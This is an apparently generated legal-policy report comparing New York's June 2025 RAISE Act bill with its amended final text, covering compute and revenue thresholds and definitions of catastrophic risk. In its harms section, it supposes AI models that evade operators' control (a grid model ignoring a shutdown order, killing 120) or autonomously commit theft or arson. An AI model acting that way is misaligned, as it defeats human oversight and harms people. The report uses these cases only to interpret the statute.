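# How the Chapter Amendments Changed New York's RAISE Act

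## The June 2025 bill, California's law and how the amendments were made

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The legislature replaced most of the June text with a version based on California's law on the same subject, adding a few stricter terms. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

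### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

People in the AI industry use "frontier model" loosely for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A statute needs a more precise test, so the bill that passed in June 2025 (the June bill), the rewritten law (the final text) and California's law all rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs text or other data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. Each round takes a great many additions and multiplications. All three texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. One chip doing a quadrillion operations a second without a pause would take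 about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

A developer can apply the test from its own records, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But the test relies on training compute, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

Under the June bill, which the New York State Senate published as *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to qualify. The final text drops the cost floor. Under the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate, the operation count also includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to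 train and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. The June bill had no such rule, so a developer could have disputed whether the later stages counted.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White (2026) of the law firm Wiley Rein, mistakenly lists the computing threshold among the things the amendments added. The threshold was already in the June bill, and the amendments added the revenue test that now applies alongside it.

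### The June bill and SB 53

Both houses passed the June bill on June 12, 2025. It applied to "large developers", companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It had to keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning a disaster that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, and it could not release a model that created such a risk. After release, it had to review the protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.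 The attorney general could sue for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

New York's legislature reprints a bill after each round of changes and adds a letter to its number. The text that passed is print B (S6953-B in the Senate, A6453-B in the Assembly). Print A, as the New York State Senate printed it, was stricter. It required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, and it barred them from retaliating against employees who disclosed dangers. The legislature removed both provisions before the vote, months before the governor's amendments, so anyone who compares print A with the final text will wrongly attribute those cuts to the amendments.

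The mistake is easy to make, since some law-firm summaries describe the wrong version of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the annual independent audit as a requirement. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* names A6453-A as the bill Hochul signed and gives the effective date as July 1, 2027, which is six months too late.

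California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after the June bill passed but before Hochul decided on it, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. Everyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new release and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers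 and creates a public computing cloud called CalCompute. New York's final text includes neither provision.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large company states publicly how it will manage the danger, and the state can punish it for not doing what it said. The June bill also required a published protocol, but it added a state standard, "unreasonable risk", which a court could have applied to the release of a model regardless of what the company's documents promised. Much of the later argument about the amendments concerns the loss of that standard.

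### From the redline to the final text

Hochul's first proposal, in December 2025, was to replace the June bill with California's law, SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported, citing people who had reviewed the document, that she had "redlined" the bill, which usually means marking deletions and insertions in a draft. Her redline crossed out the entire June text and replaced it with SB 53 almost word for word. The redline went back to the legislature on Tuesday, December 9. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, notes that the official record showed the bill as delivered to the governor by the end of that day. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

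The redline therefore amounted to a substitute bill, and the final text is based far more on it than on the June bill. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes some of the changes between the redline and the agreed version. The redline used California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and covered only those that had definitely happened. The agreed version restored the 72-hour deadline and added incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened. It also required companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them, and created a new state office to oversee the law.

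Hochul signed the June bill unaltered on December 19, 2025. The changes had to come through a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a new law soon after it is signed, on terms the governor and the legislature agreed on before the signing. The name refers to the chapter number a New York bill gets in that year's laws when it becomes law. A chapter amendment lets a governor who dislikes a bill sign it instead of vetoing it.

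Hochul gave her reason in the approval message that accompanied her signature. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection has some merit, because the main duties in the June bill depend on terms such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable risk", which the bill does not define. A company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess how a judge would interpret them. The final text is more specific about paperwork and lists ten topics that a framework must cover. It reduces the vagueness partly by dropping the vague requirement, however, and has no general standard for how much risk is too much. Each large developer sets its own thresholds.

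The message announces "certain clarifications", but the amendments that followed went further than that phrase suggests. It mentions published frameworks with standardized criteria, the 72-hour reports and the new office. It also promises that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The final text has no such clause, though it doesn't stop a developer from describing those limits.

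The signing came eight days after President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome; the White House has since asked Congress to override such laws, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts, but in late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

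The amending bill was S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. According to Pozza and colleagues, it was introduced on January 6, 2026, passed the second chamber on March 11, and was signed by the governor on March 27. "The 2025 amendments" and "the 2026 amendments" refer to the same changes, which the two sides agreed on in December 2025 and which became law in March 2026.

Commentary from the weeks in between should be read with some care, because the lawyers were describing an unpublished text. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues warn in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that they are working from reports. Their summary combines the new $500 million revenue test with the June bill's safety protocol and its rule on smaller models trained from larger ones, a combination that appears in neither the June bill nor the final text.

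The amending bill replaced the June bill's text instead of changing words within it. The June bill had put its rules into a new Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. Section 2 of the amending bill repeals that article and adds another with the same number and title. The old article had six sections and the new one has ten, and the numbering no longer matches. Section 1422, for example, covered violations in the June bill but covers reporting in the final text, so the meaning of a citation to "section 1422 of the RAISE Act" can depend on when it was written. The replacement also means that no official line-by-line markup shows which duties survived, so readers have to match the two articles by subject.

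### Eight days in March 2026

The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from December 19, 2025, that day was March 19, 2026. The legislature had passed the amending bill by then, but Hochul did not sign it until March 27, so the original date still applied. On the face of the two texts, the June bill, including its ban on unsafe releases and its $10 million fines, was in force for eight days.

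The closing sections of the amending bill do not fix this. Section 3 replaces the ninety-day rule with a date of January 1, 2027. Section 5 makes that change effective on signature, while the repeal and the new article wait until the 2025 act takes effect. The bill does not backdate the change to March 19, which would have closed the gap. Read literally, the June text came into force on March 19 and went out of force on March 27, when its starting date moved to January 1, 2027. It is due to start again on that date, the same day the repeal removes it.

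The state treats the new article as taking effect in 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the online copy of the codified article, shows the new section headings with the note "Effective January 1, 2027". One could argue that the new article came into force at once, because section 5 ties it to the date on which the 2025 act "takes effect" and the act had already taken effect on March 19. But on that reading, the new date in section 3 would have no effect.

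Hardly anyone seems to have remarked on the eight-day gap. Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the signing, relied on the text of the June bill and told readers to expect an enforceable law in the spring. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), published on the day of the signing, already used the agreed version and gave January 2027 as the effective date. The New York State Assembly's bulletin for March 2026, *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), lists three laws that took effect on March 19, and the RAISE Act is not among them. Neither DWT in April nor Pozza and colleagues in the summer mention the gap in their accounts of the finished law.

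The closest thing to a notice is a policy tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which records that the act "entered into force with a grace period" on March 19. The entry seems to combine two statutes into one account. The date is right for the June bill, but the duties listed, such as the disclosure statement and the $500 million revenue test, come from the final text, which Hochul had not yet signed. Neither text provides for a grace period.

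Any large developer that released a new frontier model in New York during those eight days without a published protocol broke the law as it then stood. The gap probably had no practical effect. The companies knew that a replacement had passed both houses, and no report has surfaced of a filing under the old text or an attempt by the attorney general to enforce it. The January date has not changed since. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on November 18 that the state had opened registration for the largest developers, who must register by January 1, 2027.

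## Which companies are covered: from computing costs to revenue

Under the June bill, a company's coverage depended on how much it had spent on training. Under the final text, a company has duties if its model is large enough, and heavier duties if its revenue is also high enough. Both texts start from a threshold of 10^26 operations, so both cover a rich company with a very large and expensive model. Their coverage differs for well-funded laboratories that sell little and for companies that have learned to train cheaply.

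### The cost tests in the June bill

Under the June bill, a model was a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in "compute cost". The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, to give it similar abilities. For instance, a developer might have the large model answer several million questions and then train the small one to give the same answers. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations it took. This rule did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

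The bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, defined "compute cost" narrowly as the price of the computing used in a model's final training run, based on the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when the training began. The definition excluded salaries, data, abandoned runs, and the many small experiments that come before a big run. Companies had to use the published average even if they owned their chips or received a bulk discount. Developers did the calculation themselves, and the bill required only that they do so "reasonably". It did not specify which published prices to average, although cloud companies charge much more per hour on demand than under a long contract.

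The bill's duties fell only on large developers, and a company became one when the compute costs of all its frontier models totaled more than $100 million. Any company with a frontier model of the usual kind already met this condition, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The condition mattered only for companies that had only distilled models. A company that spent $8 million distilling someone else's frontier model had produced a frontier model but had no duties under the bill, because it would have needed 13 such models to reach the total. The distillation clause therefore mostly affected companies that the bill already covered, by requiring the same safety protocol for their smaller, cheaper models as for their largest ones.

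A company could also become a large developer by buying all of another developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model, in which case it took over the seller's duties.

### Two tiers in the final text

The final text drops the compute-cost threshold and the distillation clause. A frontier model must still exceed 10^26 operations, but it must also be a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used in many ways. This requirement excludes specialized systems such as weather-forecasting models. The June bill covered any kind of AI model, so these would have qualified if they were large and expensive enough.

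Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. The June bill covered a newcomer only after it had finished its first frontier model, while the final text covers it from the first day of a run that it intends to take past 10^26. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's print, also requires the developer itself to have used that much computing, or to intend to. If a two-person firm downloads a very large model whose maker has published the weights and fine-tunes it for a week, the modified model's total includes the original run and so exceeds 10^26. But the firm's own share is tiny, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

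The same wording seems to exclude a company that buys a finished frontier model and continues to sell it, because the company did not train the model and the final text has no equivalent of the June bill's rule on transfers. If the buyer instead acquires the whole company that trained the model, that subsidiary remains a frontier developer, and the new owner's revenue counts toward the subsidiary's total.

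A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries. A company with revenue above the threshold therefore can't keep its AI laboratory out of this category by putting it in a subsidiary with no sales. The text does not define "control", so it is open to dispute whether an investor with a large minority stake and seats on the board is an affiliate.

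All gross revenue counts, from any business and any location. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be in the upper tier because of its grocery sales. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 1, 2028, even though 2027 might be its year of fastest growth.

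The two tiers divide the duties like this:

| Duty in the final text | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
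| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of oversight | Large frontier developers |

The lower tier's transparency report gives only the developer's website and contact information, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns testing for danger. Under the final text, the attorney general also can't fine a smaller developer for omitting the report.

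Both texts apply only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in New York State". A company with no office in the state is covered if New Yorkers can use its model.

The June bill excluded accredited colleges and universities, wherever they were, from the definition of "large developer" to the extent that they were doing academic research. The final text exempts only colleges and universities in New York State, and only for academic research. It also fully exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions with a shared, state-backed computing center, and a related institute that state law defines alongside it. Universities in other states have therefore lost their exemption, though few universities could afford a training run of this size.

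### What 10^26 operations cost

Dropping the cost floor made a difference only if a developer can exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. A rough calculation suggests some can.

The number of operations a chip does in an hour is its top speed, multiplied by its utilization (the share of that speed it reaches in practice), multiplied by 3,600 seconds. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training since 2023, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If utilization is 40%, one H100 does 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours.

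If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, one dollar buys 10^18 operations. A 10^26 run on these chips therefore costs less than $100 million if the rent is below $1.44 an hour. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the H100 handles about twice as fast. Both New York texts count 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same way, so using 8-bit numbers roughly halves the cost of a run without changing its operation count. Nvidia's next-generation B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100 in either format.

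| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Rent at which they cost $100 million | Cost at an assumed rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $1.44 an hour | $139 million at $2 an hour |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.88 an hour | $69 million at $2 an hour |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 an hour | $123 million at $4 an hour |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 an hour | $62 million at $4 an hour |

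The rents in the last column are assumed round numbers within the range that smaller cloud companies advertised in 2025. The largest clouds have often listed higher prices, and including them in an average would raise the figures, as would lower utilization. Readers can use the third column to test another price. For example, if a B200 rents for less than $6.48 an hour, an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. Newer hardware may widen the gap between the formats. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), puts the gain from 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times, compared with the usual two.

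On these assumptions, 10^26 operations would cost between $60 million and $140 million, a range that includes the June bill's floor. Two companies could have trained models with the same number of operations, and the bill might have covered only the one that used older chips.

Falling computing prices would have narrowed the bill's coverage every year. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the effective threshold is the number of operations $100 million buys. At $69 million for 10^26, that is 1.44 × 10^26 operations. If the price of an operation then fell by 30% a year, the threshold would rise to about 2.1 × 10^26 after one year and 2.9 × 10^26 after two. The bill had no mechanism for adjusting the $100 million. A chip shortage could have temporarily raised the cost of renting chips and brought some companies back under the bill. The final text keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations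 regardless of chip prices.

### Four companies under both texts

The amendments most clearly reduce the duties of a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and hardly any sales. If such a laboratory spent $300 million on computing for one very large training run, the June bill would have made it a large developer with the full set of duties. The final text puts it in the lower tier because money from investors is not revenue. The laboratory has to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a frontier AI framework. It would be in the upper tier only if it had a controlling owner with enough revenue.

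Neither text exempts a developer of distilled models for being foreign, since neither defines a covered "person" by nationality and both cover models that operate in New York, though collecting a fine abroad could be harder. A foreign company that spends $8 million distilling an American frontier model has no duties under either text. Its total spending is too low for the June bill, and so cheap a run would be far below the final text's threshold of 10^26 operations. If the company instead distilled two models at $60 million each, it would be a large developer under the June bill. At the 8-bit H100 price, each model would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, so neither would be a frontier model under the final text and the company would have no duties, however high its revenue.

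The June bill would have been hard to apply to such a company anyway. Applying it would have required showing that the larger model was itself a frontier model, and an outsider who distills a model through its public interface doesn't know how many operations its maker used to train it. The definition was also limited to "supervised" learning, in which a model learns from given examples. A developer that used the larger model to grade the smaller one's answers, and trained on the grades, could have argued that this was reinforcement learning and therefore not covered.

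Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at that price, for a compute cost of about $83 million. The June bill would not have covered the company, because the model cost too little. The final text puts it in the upper tier, with every duty in the table.

The amendments also extended coverage, on a smaller scale, to a startup with $40 million in revenue and a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $76 million. The startup was also outside the June bill but is now a frontier developer in the lower tier. Its most useful obligation to the state is to report when something goes badly wrong. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will resemble these last two, so the final text will compare better with the June bill.

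### Revenue or capability

The argument against a revenue test is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has no customers. California's legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), which the final text of the RAISE Act largely copies. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

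New York took its $500 million revenue threshold from California's SB 53, where the figure came from political bargaining rather than an estimate of danger. A committee analysis, the California State Assembly's *sb53 apcp analysis september 2025* (2025), lists the changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

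There are also good arguments for the revenue threshold. Companies already record revenue in their accounts, so nobody has to guess at it. Compute cost was a hypothetical price based on an average that the bill left vague, and the company calculating it stood to gain from a low figure. A company with revenue of half a billion dollars a year can also afford staff to write a framework, keep it current and send the state its summaries. Cesar Fernandez, who heads US state and local government relations at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting a revenue threshold of that size.

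Another advantage of the revenue test is that it matches California's, so a company that must publish a framework there can use much of the same document in New York. The benefit may extend to Illinois, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts both Illinois and New York among the states with frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. But the match may not last. The report treats which companies to cover as a choice California still faces in putting its law into practice. The recommendations announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies. If California adopts them, uniformity will no longer be a reason to favor New York's revenue test.

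A coverage test can provide certainty without relying on revenue alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to regulate companies that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An earlier Anthropic proposal, as described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, had a similar structure, with thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in spending a year. The spending test would cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales, provided it spent enough each year, and a company's research budget is not much harder to establish than its revenue. It would still exempt the startup with $40 million in revenue. New York could have added such a test, though its law would then have differed slightly from California's. The final text's coverage is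 weakest for companies that are spending heavily on powerful models but have not yet begun to sell them.

### Capable models below the line

The change from cost to revenue did not fix a deeper problem in both texts. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what models could do. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. In many cases, the models "used considerably less", according to the post as quoted by backslashN.

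The final text of the law counts reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's figures would be of little use for applying it if they left that training out. They appear to include it, since backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that they cover reinforcement learning and the rest of the training after the first, general stage. When a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, the statute also adds the new operations to those of the original run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic works this way, and the company's statement does not settle whether each model's figure includes the original run. If it does not, some of the models may be over the statutory line after all.

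If the figures are right, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under either text. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model is at or above the threshold, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably are. But the duties in the final text apply mainly to frontier models. A company's framework has to cover its frontier models, each transparency report accompanies one, and an incident is reportable only if it involves one. A serious incident with one of the smaller Claude models would not have to be reported to the state.

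This makes the loss of the distillation clause more important than it looked in 2025. Under the June bill, a model below 10^26 operations still counted if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8, one of the models he places below the line, may be partly distilled from the much larger Mythos 5. If so, the June bill could well have covered it, but the final text does not. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the guess, but distillation is an obvious option for any company that has an expensive model and wants a cheaper one with similar abilities.

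The threshold will also cover less over time, because better training methods get more ability from each operation. Kaplan credits these methods with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Nesov illustrates the effect with guessed numbers. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, a developer could now reach the same ability with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold. Another threefold improvement would bring that down to about 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

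One remedy is to lower the computing threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal sets it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected in October to a bill with this threshold, drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection is reasonable for any law that relies on operations alone, since cheaper computing will let many companies reach 10^25. It is much weaker against a law that also has a financial test, as Anthropic's June proposal does, because a small company could then pass 10^25 without taking on any duties. New York already has a revenue threshold for its heavier duties, so it could lower the computing threshold and apply only the lighter duties to the additional small developers.

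Other remedies would rely less on operations. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is based first on whether a model is capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and adds financial thresholds to capture very large developers. Judging capability is closer to the law's purpose, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Loss reflects improvements in method that an operation count misses, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model could gain dangerous skills without any change in its loss figure.

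A lower threshold would still depend on the developers' own calculations. Nesov had put one group of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 operations and, after Kaplan's post, thought the true figure might be a quarter of that. If a well-informed outsider can be that far off, the state can't easily tell which models are over the threshold. The final text does not expressly require anyone to report an operation count, and a company that concludes it is below 10^26 doesn't have to file anything. The office that administers the law could ask registered companies for the number, but it has no express power to change the threshold. From 2028, its annual report is to include any updates it recommends to the law, and the legislature would decide whether to lower the threshold.

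## Which harms the law is about

Both texts require a covered developer to plan for only one class of disaster, which the June bill called "critical harm" and the final text calls "catastrophic risk". The definitions of these terms determine what a developer's safety document must address and which incidents it must report. In the June bill, the definition also set the scope of the ban on unsafe releases. Neither text requires developers to compensate victims.

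Each definition requires a minimum amount of harm, one of a list of ways the harm can come about, and a causal link to the developer's model. So there must be a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses in every case. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a summary of the final text by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, misses this by listing mass casualties, weapons assistance, autonomous crime and loss of control as four separate risks. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its user's control and hurt nobody would qualify.

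| Element | June bill: critical harm | Final text: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Financial loss | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, in a single incident, ignoring lost equity value |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Their creation or use | Expert-level help in creating or releasing them |
| Autonomous conduct | Any penal-law crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
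| Loss of control | Not listed | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Causal link | Caused or materially enabled, with a stricter rule for harm done by a human | Materially contribute |

### Fifty casualties and a single incident

The new casualty threshold extends the law to disasters with 51 to 99 casualties. New York took the number from California, which had recently adopted it. In July 2025, SB 53 still required more than 100 casualties, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. By September the figure was 50, which broadened California's definition, though most other changes to the definition in those weeks narrowed it.

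The lower number probably matters little when a developer decides how to test a model, because a test of weapons knowledge can't show whether an attack the model might assist would kill 70 people or 700. The number matters more after a disaster, when the victims can be counted and the developer has to decide whether the event is reportable.

The single-incident requirement is new, since the June bill let harm add up over any period. The phrase "single incident" probably limits casualties as well as financial losses, because the list of things the model must be doing depends on it. But the phrase comes right after the $1 billion figure, so one could argue that it limits only financial losses.

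The final text also excludes a fall in the value of equity from damage to property. If an AI-run cyberattack destroyed $400 million of equipment and took $5 billion off the victim's market value, only the $400 million would count. The June bill had no such rule. It counted damages to "rights in money or property", so a lawyer could have argued that shares were included.

Thresholds this high exclude many harms under either text. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) says SB 53's figures, which New York now shares, provide clear trigger points, but gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and reaches neither figure. The paper contrasts this with DORA, the European Union's law on computer failures at financial firms, which uses several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours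 of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A law about catastrophes can reasonably ignore small events, but many serious AI incidents would cause losses between €100,000 and $1 billion.

### Weapons, crimes and loss of control

Under the June bill, harm from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon could qualify as critical harm, however basic the model's help. The final text requires "expert-level assistance", which it does not define. Explaining a technique that only specialists know is clearly expert-level help, but people could dispute whether teaching a beginner ordinary laboratory skills, as a good instructor would, also counts.

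Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, has published two comparisons of the New York and California laws that assess this phrase differently. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written before the signing, calls it a lower bar than the June bill's requirement that the model cause or materially enable the harm. The version written after the signing calls it a relatively high standard. The later assessment is more accurate, because "materially enabled" describes the effect of the help, while "expert-level" describes the kind of help, for which the June bill set no minimum.

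The second route concerns what a model does by itself. Under both texts, the test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it. A commenter on Zvi's *rtfb the raise act*, a close reading of the June bill, pointed out that such crimes require a guilty state of mind, which an AI model arguably lacks. The test avoids this problem by treating the conduct as if it were a human's.

The June bill covered almost any serious crime, while the final text covers a cyberattack or one of four named crimes. Arson is not one of the four. If a model controlling industrial equipment deliberately started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the June bill would have covered it. The final text would cover it only if the model's conduct also amounted to a cyberattack or the model had evaded someone's control. It is less clear whether the final text covers reckless killing.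 Manslaughter is not on the list, but assault is, and New York's penal law treats recklessly injuring someone as a form of assault, so the attorney general could argue that such deaths count.

The final text also makes it harder to show that the model acted alone. The June bill required "no meaningful human intervention", while the final text also requires no meaningful oversight or supervision. Suppose an employee watches and understands what an AI agent is doing but does nothing while it empties thousands of bank accounts. Nobody intervened, so the June bill's condition was probably met. But the employee was arguably supervising, which could take the theft outside this part of the final text.

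The third route, evading control, is new. Cooley describes the amended definition as relying on "the same general categories of model conduct", which understates this addition. For example, a model that manages part of a power grid might keep operating after its operators order it to stop, causing a blackout that kills 120 people. The final text can cover this without anyone having to show, as the June bill required, that a human who did the same would have committed a crime.

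The final text also counts harm from a model's development, which could include the model's escape during training. The June bill listed only the developer's use, storage or release of a model. The New York State Senate's published text of the bill's first print, from March 2025, had included "creation", but the legislature removed the word before the vote.

### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

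The June bill was at its most demanding when a human attacker used a model to cause harm. It attributed the harm to the developer only if three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

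The second condition would have been the hardest to meet. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that someone will ask for help with a weapon, but a judge might hesitate to call a successful massacre a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. If applied strictly, the condition could have excluded most attacks with weapons of mass destruction, since the attacker is normally a person. The attorney general's best evidence would have been the company's own tests. If they showed that the model could guide a beginner through an attack and the company released it anyway, it would have been easier to argue that the harm was probable. Zvi, who supported the bill, took the whole definition to mean "if you trigger this provision you screwed up".

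The legislature itself added this strictness. The first print had a much looser test, which attributed an attacker's harm to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". It also treated conduct as autonomous if there was only "limited" human intervention. Gluck's earlier comparison quotes that phrase as if it were still in the bill.

The third condition in the June bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, was that the harm could reasonably have been prevented. The Future of Privacy Forum's article and Gluck's earlier comparison also reverse this condition, saying that the harm could *not* have been reasonably prevented. That version would have excused careless developers and covered only those who could not have prevented the harm.

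The final text replaces all three conditions with a test of whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. It doesn't define the phrase, but contributing to something ordinarily means less than enabling it. A model that saved an experienced weapons maker three months of work contributed to his attack, even if he could have carried it out without the model. The developer also has to deal with a risk even if nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

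The final text still gives developers some protection because it covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes disasters that no one could have anticipated. But foreseeability now applies to the risk as a whole, and the attacker's conduct no longer has to be probable.

### Three exclusions

The final text, as the New York State Senate printed it, excludes risks from three sources. The June bill had none of these exclusions.

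The first exclusion covers information that the public can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the passage does not create a catastrophic risk. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from forty papers, resolves the contradictions between them and produces a workable plan. The better reading is that the exclusion does not apply, because the plan is not public even though each fact in it is. A developer also can't rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, because that chatbot is itself a foundation model.

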